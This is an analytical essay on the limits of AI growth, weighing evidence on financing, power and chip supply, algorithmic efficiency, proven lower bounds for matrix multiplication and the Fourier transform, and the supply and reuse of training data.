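People disagree about whether finance is already the main limit. An article from The Information on a panel of executives from the cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The three cloud companies are much smaller than the hyperscalers and probably find it harder to raise money.

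Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's annualised revenue supports this, having risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion on computing, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But Anthropic's growth doesn't guarantee that the whole industry will earn enough, since some of it may have come at the expense of rivals that are also building data centres.

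### Electricity and chip supply

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips would have drawn over 10 gigawatts at full load, not counting other server parts or cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and the energy efficiency of chips doubles every three years, their electricity demand will double every year. The chips alone would need about 500 gigawatts by mid-2031, as much electricity as the United States now uses on average.

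Individual sites face limits earlier. A study quoted by Human Progress found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. At that rate, the largest one would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, but must then send intermediate results over long distances.

So far, electricity has not stopped the growth. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Companies can also afford to pay extra to get power sooner. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so doubling the electricity price would add little to the total.

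However, construction plans show early signs of a slowdown. The computing capacity of the largest data centre doubled every seven months after August 2024. The largest now, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. If that pace continued, the largest data centre would have the equivalent of 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by then. A larger site could still appear, but its construction would need to start soon.

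Chip supply is tight too. The packaging shortage has eased, but the Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory as increasingly a binding constraint as models grow. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, so developers who rented chips got less computation per dollar than the year before, even though new chips offered better value to buyers. Production can still expand quickly. Google's partner Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

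### How long the growth can last

In its November 2026 summary of trends, Epoch AI describes the growth in computing, power and spending as apparently "set to continue through 2030", but in its May analysis it argues that growth in computing cannot be sustained for long "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The cost of a single training run supports the May analysis. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the largest run at the end of 2030 will cost about $460 billion, more than a third of what analysts expect the hyperscalers to invest in total that year.

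A government could pay for a larger training run than a company could. Epoch AI estimated that an American national project, spending a share of the economy comparable to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, could train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. If training compute grew five-fold each year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that size in early 2029.

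The strongest argument for continued growth is that AI earns the money to pay for it. Revenue has grown extremely fast, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated investment. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can keep growing for a few years by taking a larger share. If AI also made the whole economy grow much faster, the limit on spending would rise too. Otherwise, five-fold growth probably ends by around 2030. Training compute would still grow after that, because companies would keep adding chips and the new chips would be better.

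A slowdown in spending would also delay Kurzweil's first threshold, the point when one year's new hardware matches all human brains, at 10²⁶ computations per second. He expected the world to reach it in the early 2030s by spending $1 trillion a year. Spending is already approaching that level, but the AI chips sold in 2025 perform only about 1.3 × 10²² operations per second, about 1/7,600 of the threshold. If the computing power sold each year kept growing 2.5-fold annually, it would reach the threshold around 2035, but spending would have to rise about 160-fold from its 2025 level, to more than the economic output of the United States. If hyperscaler spending instead stays at $1.2 trillion a year, almost all the remaining growth has to come from improvements in price-performance, and the threshold moves to about 2045.

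## Improvements in algorithms

Better algorithms achieve more with each operation, so they could keep AI improving after spending on chips levels off. They are also the obvious candidate for the second exponential trend in Kurzweil's forecast, the one in software. Estimates of their progress range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, and part of the measured gain comes from bigger computers and better data.

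### Measuring a method by the computing it saves

Researchers measure improvements in algorithms by choosing a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and tracking how much computing each new method needs to reach it. Suppose a method from 2020 needs 10²² operations and one from 2022 needs 10²¹. Efficiency has risen tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year, and the computing required has halved every 7.2 months. If developers in 2022 also train with 25 times as much compute, their effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) is 250 times that of 2020, so their model should perform as well as one trained with the 2020 method and 250 times the 2020 compute.

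This calculation assumes that the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If it reduces compute tenfold for small models and a hundredfold for large ones, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on model size.

### Studies from 2013 to 2024

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) looked at logic problems, chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. In these fields, the gains from better algorithms were about 50 to 100 percent as large as those from better hardware. Progress mostly came in small steps and formed fairly smooth curves, although the data were noisy.

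Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson found much more uneven progress in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They used textbooks and research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families had barely improved, while 14 percent had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. Between 30 and 43 percent had improved at least as fast as hardware, and the share was higher for larger problems. These results differ from Grace's partly because she tracked working programs, which engineers keep tuning, whereas Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Those changes tend to come in jumps.

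Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI published the first well-known measurement for neural networks in 2020. They found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in image recognition, with 44 times less training compute. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, a rate that *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses as a historical yardstick. A later statistical study of image recognition by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the training compute needed halved every nine months. Its 95 percent interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so the two results are compatible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the later study for its own estimates.

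The standard figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected over 200 results, published between 2012 and 2023, on two sets of test text used to measure how well a model predicts the next word. They fitted a formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data and date. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a 1.5-fold to 64-fold reduction in compute per year.

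Anson Ho, the lead author, described a more basic limitation of the formula in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. The formula assumes that algorithms improve exponentially with time, so a good fit gives a growth rate but doesn't test whether the growth is exponential. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. If those with the best methods also train the largest models, improvements can be attributed to the wrong cause. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated, an objection Ho called "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

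### Removing one improvement at a time

Another way to check the total is to add up the individual improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement and measure how much more compute the network then needs to reach the same error. The experiments used small versions of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which began replacing the older LSTM in 2017. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once.

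Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so their effects partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for three things they had not tested: designs that run only part of the network for each word (about twofold), better ways of cutting text into tokens (1.6-fold) and better data (threefold). These raised the total gain to about 76-fold. Ho's study implies a gain of 22,000-fold, about 290 times as large.

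To explain the gap, they trained both designs at sizes from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. By contrast, removing all the smaller improvements made since 2017 at once increased the compute needed by about the same factor at every size.

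They identified one other improvement that depends on scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text, but the rule allotted too little to text. DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. The mistake hardly mattered for small models, but it wasted more compute as models grew.

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level the researchers use for 2023, gives a much larger total:

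| Source of the gain since the LSTM | Factor | Share of the gain on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

This gain averages 2.1-fold a year over 11 years and is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold. But the paper attributes most of the gap to two changes, one of which is far larger than everything else. At 10¹⁶ training operations, the same improvements give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

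The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, five orders of magnitude short of the scale in the table. Researchers have also tuned LSTMs less thoroughly than Transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than these did. Making the difference between the two slopes 25 percent larger or smaller changes the total, but the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of it. I put more weight on the finding that the gain grows with scale than on the figure of 352.

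### How growth in computing shows up as progress in algorithms

Suppose a model's error, above some unavoidable minimum, falls as a power of its training compute C. It is a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one, where β is larger than α. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs a larger amount C′, given by a·C′^(−α) = b·C^(−β). The measured gain in efficiency is therefore

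C′/C = k · C^(β/α − 1), where k = (a/b)^(1/α).

If training compute grows by a factor of G each year, the measured gain grows by a factor of G^(β/α − 1) each year, even if the algorithm has not changed since the switch.

Gundlach and colleagues give an example with a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a plain Transformer, over which they have a constant twofold advantage. The researchers assumed that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which makes the exponent in the formula about 0.35. If spending levelled off and training compute grew only as fast as price-performance, at 49 percent a year, the apparent progress in algorithms would drop from 63 percent to about 15 percent a year.

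A developer who scales up a Transformer pulls further ahead of a rival with an LSTM. But this part of algorithmic progress stops when growth in computing stops, so it can't replace that growth as a second source of exponential improvement.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since the Transformer have raised efficiency less than tenfold in total, or roughly 30 percent a year. It also disputes a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because some of the gains he includes may be counted twice. For example, a company might add chips and see its utilisation fall from 60 to 40 percent until its engineers restore it. They might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but anyone who assumes steady utilisation has already counted that gain as extra computing. Such gains are also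 limited, since utilisation can't exceed 100 percent. The tenfold figure is a rough guess based largely on Gundlach's results, and the essay's writer admits to having no experience of training language models.

Scale cannot be the whole explanation, though, because leading models improved greatly in the years after GPT-4 even though their training compute grew little. Ho thinks improvements in data explain this progress more easily.

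### Better data and distillation

A method can appear more efficient because its developers trained the model on better text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares two language models, Llama 2 and the later Qwen3. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much like the material in benchmarks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark tests. Some of the measured progress therefore comes from shifting effort towards what benchmarks measure.

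Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, can inflate the figures further. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. This is a 33-fold gain only if the teacher's compute is left out. If the teacher took 100 units of compute and the student 3, producing the student from scratch took 103. Distillation copies an existing ability with little extra compute but doesn't by itself provide a new one.

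This matters most for estimates of catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of performance falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 60-fold yearly gain from one way of averaging the trends and a 16-fold gain from their median. Such trends often rest on a few models. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. Extending that rate over a year would give a gain of 5¹², or about 240-million-fold.

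The falling price of using AI is a separate measure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the efficiency of running models at a fixed benchmark score improves about threefold a year. Ho's figure for training is similar, but this is a coincidence if most of the improvement in running models comes from distillation into smaller models, as the online essay argues.

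### Repeating the experiment with a fixed budget

The cleanest test would run each year's methods on the same hardware with the same number of operations, so that any improvement had to come from the methods or the data. Patel and Han (2026) came close to this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models from scratch on combinations of the two. Their largest budget was 10¹⁹ operations, or about seven hours on one H100 at 40 percent utilisation. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests.

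Over the six years, better data reduced the computing needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. When both changed together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65. That is close to the current growth in computing per dollar and much slower than most estimates based on released models.

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from better data and better recipes are mostly independent, because simply adding their effects explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. Their compute figures fit this conclusion less well. Independent gains would multiply to 44-fold, but 1.57-fold a year comes to only 15-fold over six years. The two seem to overlap, as the improvements in Gundlach's ablations did.

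Progress was also uneven. Models trained on the Pile, a newer collection of text, did much worse on these tests than models trained on its predecessor, probably because the Pile contained so many patents, legal opinions and scientific papers. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe at the largest budget, though noise may explain that. Seven yearly recipes, with reversals among them, are too few to show whether progress was exponential or came in a few steps.

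Experiments with a small fixed computing budget also miss some progress. Many changes to training recipes keep very large runs from failing, but they save no computing in a seven-hour run. Careful selection of text, however, may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost everything. Researchers could test whether efficiency gains depend on scale by repeating the experiment at 10¹⁹, 10²¹ and 10²³ operations. If efficiency grew equally fast at all three, methods and data would be improving independently of scale. If it grew faster at the larger budgets, the difference would be due to scale. But a single run at 10²³ takes 10,000 times as much computing as the largest runs in this experiment.

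A cheaper check is to retrain an old model with current methods. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. The online essay suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine sixfold from cheaper hardware, eightfold from better data, fivefold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from fitting the program to the chips. The split is guesswork, but it would mean that learning algorithms alone improved by only about 26 percent a year.

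### The current estimates

Epoch AI has long estimated that algorithms improve about threefold a year, and it repeated that figure in December 2025 for training techniques and data together. Two months later, Ho included post-training and put his own best guess at tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He added that this guess could easily change.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
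|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at a small fixed budget | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 (one standard deviation) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Released language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.5–64 (90%) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) |
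| MIRI (overall guess) | Catch-up progress over the next year | 20-fold | 2–200 (80%) |

The low estimates come from controlled experiments on small models, and the high ones from comparisons of released models or judgements about them. Scale, post-training, distillation and a focus on benchmarks all raise the estimates based on released models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merged many test scores and estimated gains of about sixfold a year, but had too little data to check whether the gains depended on scale.

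Ho's figure of a tenfold improvement a year is hard to reconcile with the known changes in design. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came nearly six years after GPT-2 and has a similar basic structure, yet at that rate its methods would be almost a million times as efficient. Ho himself finds this implausible unless data and scale account for much of the gain. Changes in design do still bring large gains, however. Three changes to the Transformer helped DeepSeek-V3 use a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best open model.

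*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the gains that all developers share from those specific to one company. Shared improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold while training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the shared improvements contributed about a fifth of the combined growth. Companies differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same ability. This undermines the assumption in Ho's 2024 formula that companies' methods are equal, and published methods may omit much of what the leading companies know.

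The evidence for a steady threefold improvement each year is therefore weak. Methods and data have improved, probably at least as fast as price-performance, but the evidence doesn't establish a constant doubling time.

### Can a few jumps make an exponential?

Two changes account for 88 percent of the gain in Gundlach's reconstruction, so the slope of a straight line fitted to the series depends on whether the chosen period includes those jumps. For example, a series that starts with the LSTM includes the switch to the Transformer, which a series starting in 2018 leaves out.

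As with Kurzweil's succession of computing methods, jumps produce exponential improvement only if they arrive regularly and each multiplies efficiency by a similar factor. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and work through a problem in steps before answering, are a plausible third jump. Ho and a colleague estimated that they improve results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, though they use much more computing per answer. Three jumps of such different sizes can't confirm a regular pattern.

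Matrix multiplication shows how long the wait for a better algorithm can be. The ordinary method of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the exponent. The exponents up to August 2026 come from Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). The last column ignores constant factors, which are large in practice.

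| Date | Lowest known exponent | Steps saved for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | – |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 6-fold |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 310-fold |
| 2012 | 2.3729 | 320-fold |
| 2024 | 2.3713 | 330-fold |
| August 2026 | 2.3712 | 330-fold |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 1,000-fold |

The 36 years after the third row brought a gain of about 5 percent, whereas an exponential fitted to the first three rows would have predicted enormous gains by 2012. OpenAI's AI-generated result then tripled the saving in a single step.

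### Proven floors

Some problems have a limit that no future algorithm can pass. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is one example. Computing it directly for n samples takes about n² steps, while the fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million samples, that cut the work from about 10¹² steps to 2 × 10⁷, a 50,000-fold reduction.

For decades nobody found a method whose number of steps grew more slowly. In October 2026 OpenAI published one that was very slightly better, though Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, noted that it was faster only in a very theoretical sense. On 24 November OpenAI proved almost exactly how far such improvements can go. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the proof covers linear circuits, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available.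 Such a circuit can compute the transform in about n√(log n) steps, apart from an extra factor of log n raised to an arbitrarily small power, and no such circuit can use fewer than a constant times n√(log n) steps. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, has verified both bounds.

The floor exists because the Fourier transform can't be broken down into a very simple table of numbers plus a limited set of corrections, whereas any circuit with too few steps could be. With a million samples, the old method's factor of log n is roughly 20 and the new one's √(log n) is between four and five. Ignoring constant factors, any program could therefore gain at most four- to fivefold. For a billion samples, the limit is about 5.5-fold. The method's efficiency rose 50,000-fold in one step and can never rise much further, so it does not improve exponentially.

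An apparent limit is much weaker evidence than a proven one. Experts widely believed that n log n was the best possible running time for multiplying whole numbers until OpenAI's October algorithm beat it, as Harvey (2026) recalls in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. Lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can beat a given running time, are also much rarer than faster algorithms. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found the lower bounds the more shocking half of the November results.

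One of those bounds concerns matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. OpenAI proved that its lowest possible exponent is 2.25, so the last row of the table is final. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the theorem also sets a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n × n matrices of any size. For n = 10,000 that is 5 × 10⁸, compared with 10¹² by the ordinary method, so no exact method of this kind can cut the number of multiplications more than 2,000-fold. Neither result speeds up practical programs, whose running time depends heavily on moving data.

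The bound limits the minimum computing needed to multiply given matrices, but developers can also design networks that need fewer or smaller matrices. Some already do this by running only part of a network for each word. Nobody has proved a minimum amount of computing for training an AI to a given level of ability.

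## Training data

Even with better algorithms and more chips, AI models still need examples to learn from. Language models have learned mostly from text that people published on the internet, and the supply of that text is finite.

A token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes, averages about 0.8 English words. During training, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Under DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla rule, a given amount of training compute produces the best model when there are about 20 training tokens per parameter. Data sets should then grow with the square root of training compute, or about 2.2-fold a year when compute grows fivefold a year.

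### The growth of data sets

Epoch AI estimates that data sets for language models have grown 3.7-fold a year, doubling roughly every six months. Its list of models ends in August 2025. The last row below comes from The Decoder, with the release date from NVIDIA (2026).

| Model | Date | Size of data set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1 billion |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 370 billion |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
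| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion |

Growth was fastest at the start, when data sets were tiny. It averaged 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to Qwen3, and over the following year the largest data set in the table did not grow. Had it grown 3.7-fold that year, it would have reached about 130 trillion tokens by April 2026. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that figure is doubtful because it lists only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day.

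This plateau doesn't prove that text is running out. Training compute also grew slowly for most leading models after GPT-4, and companies often keep the size of their data sets secret.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in June 2024. The revised version estimates the supply in four steps:

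1. Google's index, a stand-in for the searchable web, holds about 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these figures gives 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uneven uncertainties gives a median of 510 trillion, with an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.
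3. Much of this text is of little use. Earlier filtering experiments suggested that developers can train on 10 to 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance.
4. Developers can train on the same text more than once, which makes it worth three to five times as much.

In their summary, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They assumed that the amount of text on the web grows by 0 to 10 percent a year.

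The projection of demand for training data combined two estimates. The first assumed that data sets would keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as they had in the past, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The second calculated the number of tokens, D, from a forecast of training compute, C. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with one parameter for every 20 tokens needs C = 6 × (D/20) × D operations, so D = √(20C/6). Demand was projected to equal supply at about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The median estimate of when this would happen was 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032.

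The original 2022 forecast wrongly predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, because it counted only about 10 trillion tokens of such text. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than collections of books and papers, and that training on the same text more than once did little harm.

The 2024 forecast has not failed, but demand has grown more slowly than its historical projection, which implies about 58 trillion tokens for 2026, well above the largest data set in the table. Without the allowance for repetition, however, the usable stock is only 50 to 200 trillion tokens. If all of Qwen3's data had been human text from the web, that data would have made up 20 to 70 percent of the stock.

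*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) states that high-quality text now limits this stage of training more than computing power does, and that developers commonly train on their best sources several times. In one example, described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), developers trained on 10 trillion tokens, filtered the same collection again by a much stricter standard, and trained on another trillion tokens from what was left.

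Estimates of the supply depend heavily on that standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that there are about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text and says that data sets are approaching this limit, but Qwen3's training data set was more than three times that size.

### Repeating the same text

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much repetition adds. They trained small models, with 23 to 361 million parameters, for up to 16 passes over the same text. For each repeated run, they worked out how much fresh text would have produced the same error in a single pass. If U is the number of different tokens, D the number the model trained on, and U_eq the equivalent amount of fresh text, then the average value of a repeated token is

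η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U).

An η of 1 means that repeated text is as useful as fresh text, and 0 means that it is useless. For a second pass, η was between 0.87 and 1.02. It fell to one half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. By then, the text is worth about 2.5 to 5.5 times as much as in a single pass, close to the allowance in the 2024 forecast.

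Too many passes over the same text make a model worse, because it memorises the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. With a fixed amount of text, larger models reach this point after fewer passes. The best number of passes was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and four for one with 2 billion.

Better training methods can produce better models from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorisation, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimate that the standard method, which already repeats text, would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. The estimate assumes unlimited computing power, and their data sets were thousands of times smaller than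 those of leading models.

### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the stock of images at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and that of video at 1,350 trillion, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens. Adding both to the 510 trillion tokens of web text would make the raw stock about four times as large, enough for less than two more years of growth at 2.4-fold a year.

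The conversion measures size rather than usefulness. A frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph of text, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and consecutive frames are often nearly identical. Villalobos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models benefited somewhat from training on an even mix of text and another kind of data, but this doesn't show how many hours of video can replace a book. Researchers could find out by adding video to a fixed amount of text and measuring how much extra text would bring the same improvement on language tests.

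Social media and messaging apps hold perhaps another 2,000 trillion tokens of text, much of it private. Villalobos and colleagues think that using it all would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write is too expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

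### Text written by models

Language models can write far more text than people can, but making that text useful for training is difficult. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had a small language model rewrite human text, either in different words or in a new form, such as a question and answer. They trained this model to produce clear text that stayed faithful to the original and covered what the student model had not yet learned. They then trained student models on the originals and the rewrites.

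A student model with 400 million parameters, trained only on repeats of 800 million tokens of human text, got the same test scores as it would have with 6.6 billion fresh tokens. Adding rewritten text raised the equivalent amount of fresh text to 34.1 billion tokens, a 5.2-fold gain. For a student model with 2 billion parameters, the gain was 3.4-fold.

The results depend strongly on the quality of the rewriting. Before its special training, the rewriting model gave wrong or unsupported answers in 57 percent of its question-and-answer texts, and the gain for the smaller student model was only 2.1-fold.

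Some of the gain may also come from training on text that resembles the tests in format. The larger student model scored 47 percent on common-sense questions, compared with 42 percent for a model trained on the same number of fresh human tokens. But it scored lower at choosing how a passage continues, at 54 percent compared with 56 percent. The model that wrote the training text had learned from a much larger body of text, and some of that knowledge may have passed to the students despite the checks.

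When models are trained repeatedly on unchecked model output, each generation also loses some of the variety in human writing, and the next learns from the narrower result, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. Mixing in human text reduces the loss. DeepSeek removed mass-produced, automatically generated text from the web pages it used to train V4.

### Practice tasks

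In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. In some fields, a computer can do the scoring, for example by running a program the model wrote or checking a mathematical answer. Developers then need tasks and a checker, but no human solutions. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way in 2017 by playing against itself.

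The evidence on how much reinforcement learning improves language models is indirect. Reasoning models rely heavily on it. Epoch AI reports that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index combining many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year, while models without such reasoning have gained only 6. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap, since reasoning models also use more computing for each answer. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning for V4, training separate specialist models and then combining their skills in one model.

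A practice attempt can produce thousands of tokens but very little new information. If a model solves a task with probability p, learning whether it passed provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit when p is one half, but only 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 99 percent of the time or 1 percent of the time. The tasks therefore have to get harder as the model improves. More detailed scoring can provide more information, but a flawed checker also rewards wrong answers that happen to pass.

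Many subjects have no easy and reliable way to check answers. Researchers are trying to train models to judge answers in these subjects, but these models make mistakes too.

### Counting tokens or information

The number of tokens in a dataset can double every year through copying alone, which adds no information. The usual statistics only partly avoid this problem. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts unique data points, so it leaves out exact repeats, but it can still count two versions of the same article as different data.

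Even a formula that values repetition generously shows how far the two measures can diverge. If a model makes R passes over U different tokens, the equivalent amount of fresh text is

U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))],

where R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. Huang and colleagues found an R* of 14.6 for models with 100 different tokens per parameter. The table applies this to 10 trillion tokens of text:

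| Passes | Tokens in training | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 104 trillion |
| 64 | 640 trillion | 154 trillion |

The number of training tokens quadruples from row to row, but their value approaches a ceiling of 156 trillion. Huang and colleagues tested only one to four passes, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Chai and Xiong's results suggest that the true values are lower.

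Fresh-text equivalents are therefore a better unit than tokens. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a similar measure for repeated, paraphrased and distilled text. Researchers could separate growth in tokens from growth in information by training identical models on samples of each year's data sets and comparing them with models trained on a fixed collection of fresh human text. If the number of tokens kept doubling while their fresh-text equivalent levelled off, the token count would be growing exponentially but the information would not.

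The comparison would need several kinds of test, because rewritten text can raise scores on quiz questions and lower them on other tests. It would also require access to the data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined 41 releases of models that anyone can download. Developers adequately disclosed the size of the data set for 37 releases, but the mix of subjects for only three and the mix of languages for only two.

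### Will data end the trend?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". Growth rates support him for human text. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3 percent a year, doubling every 23 years.

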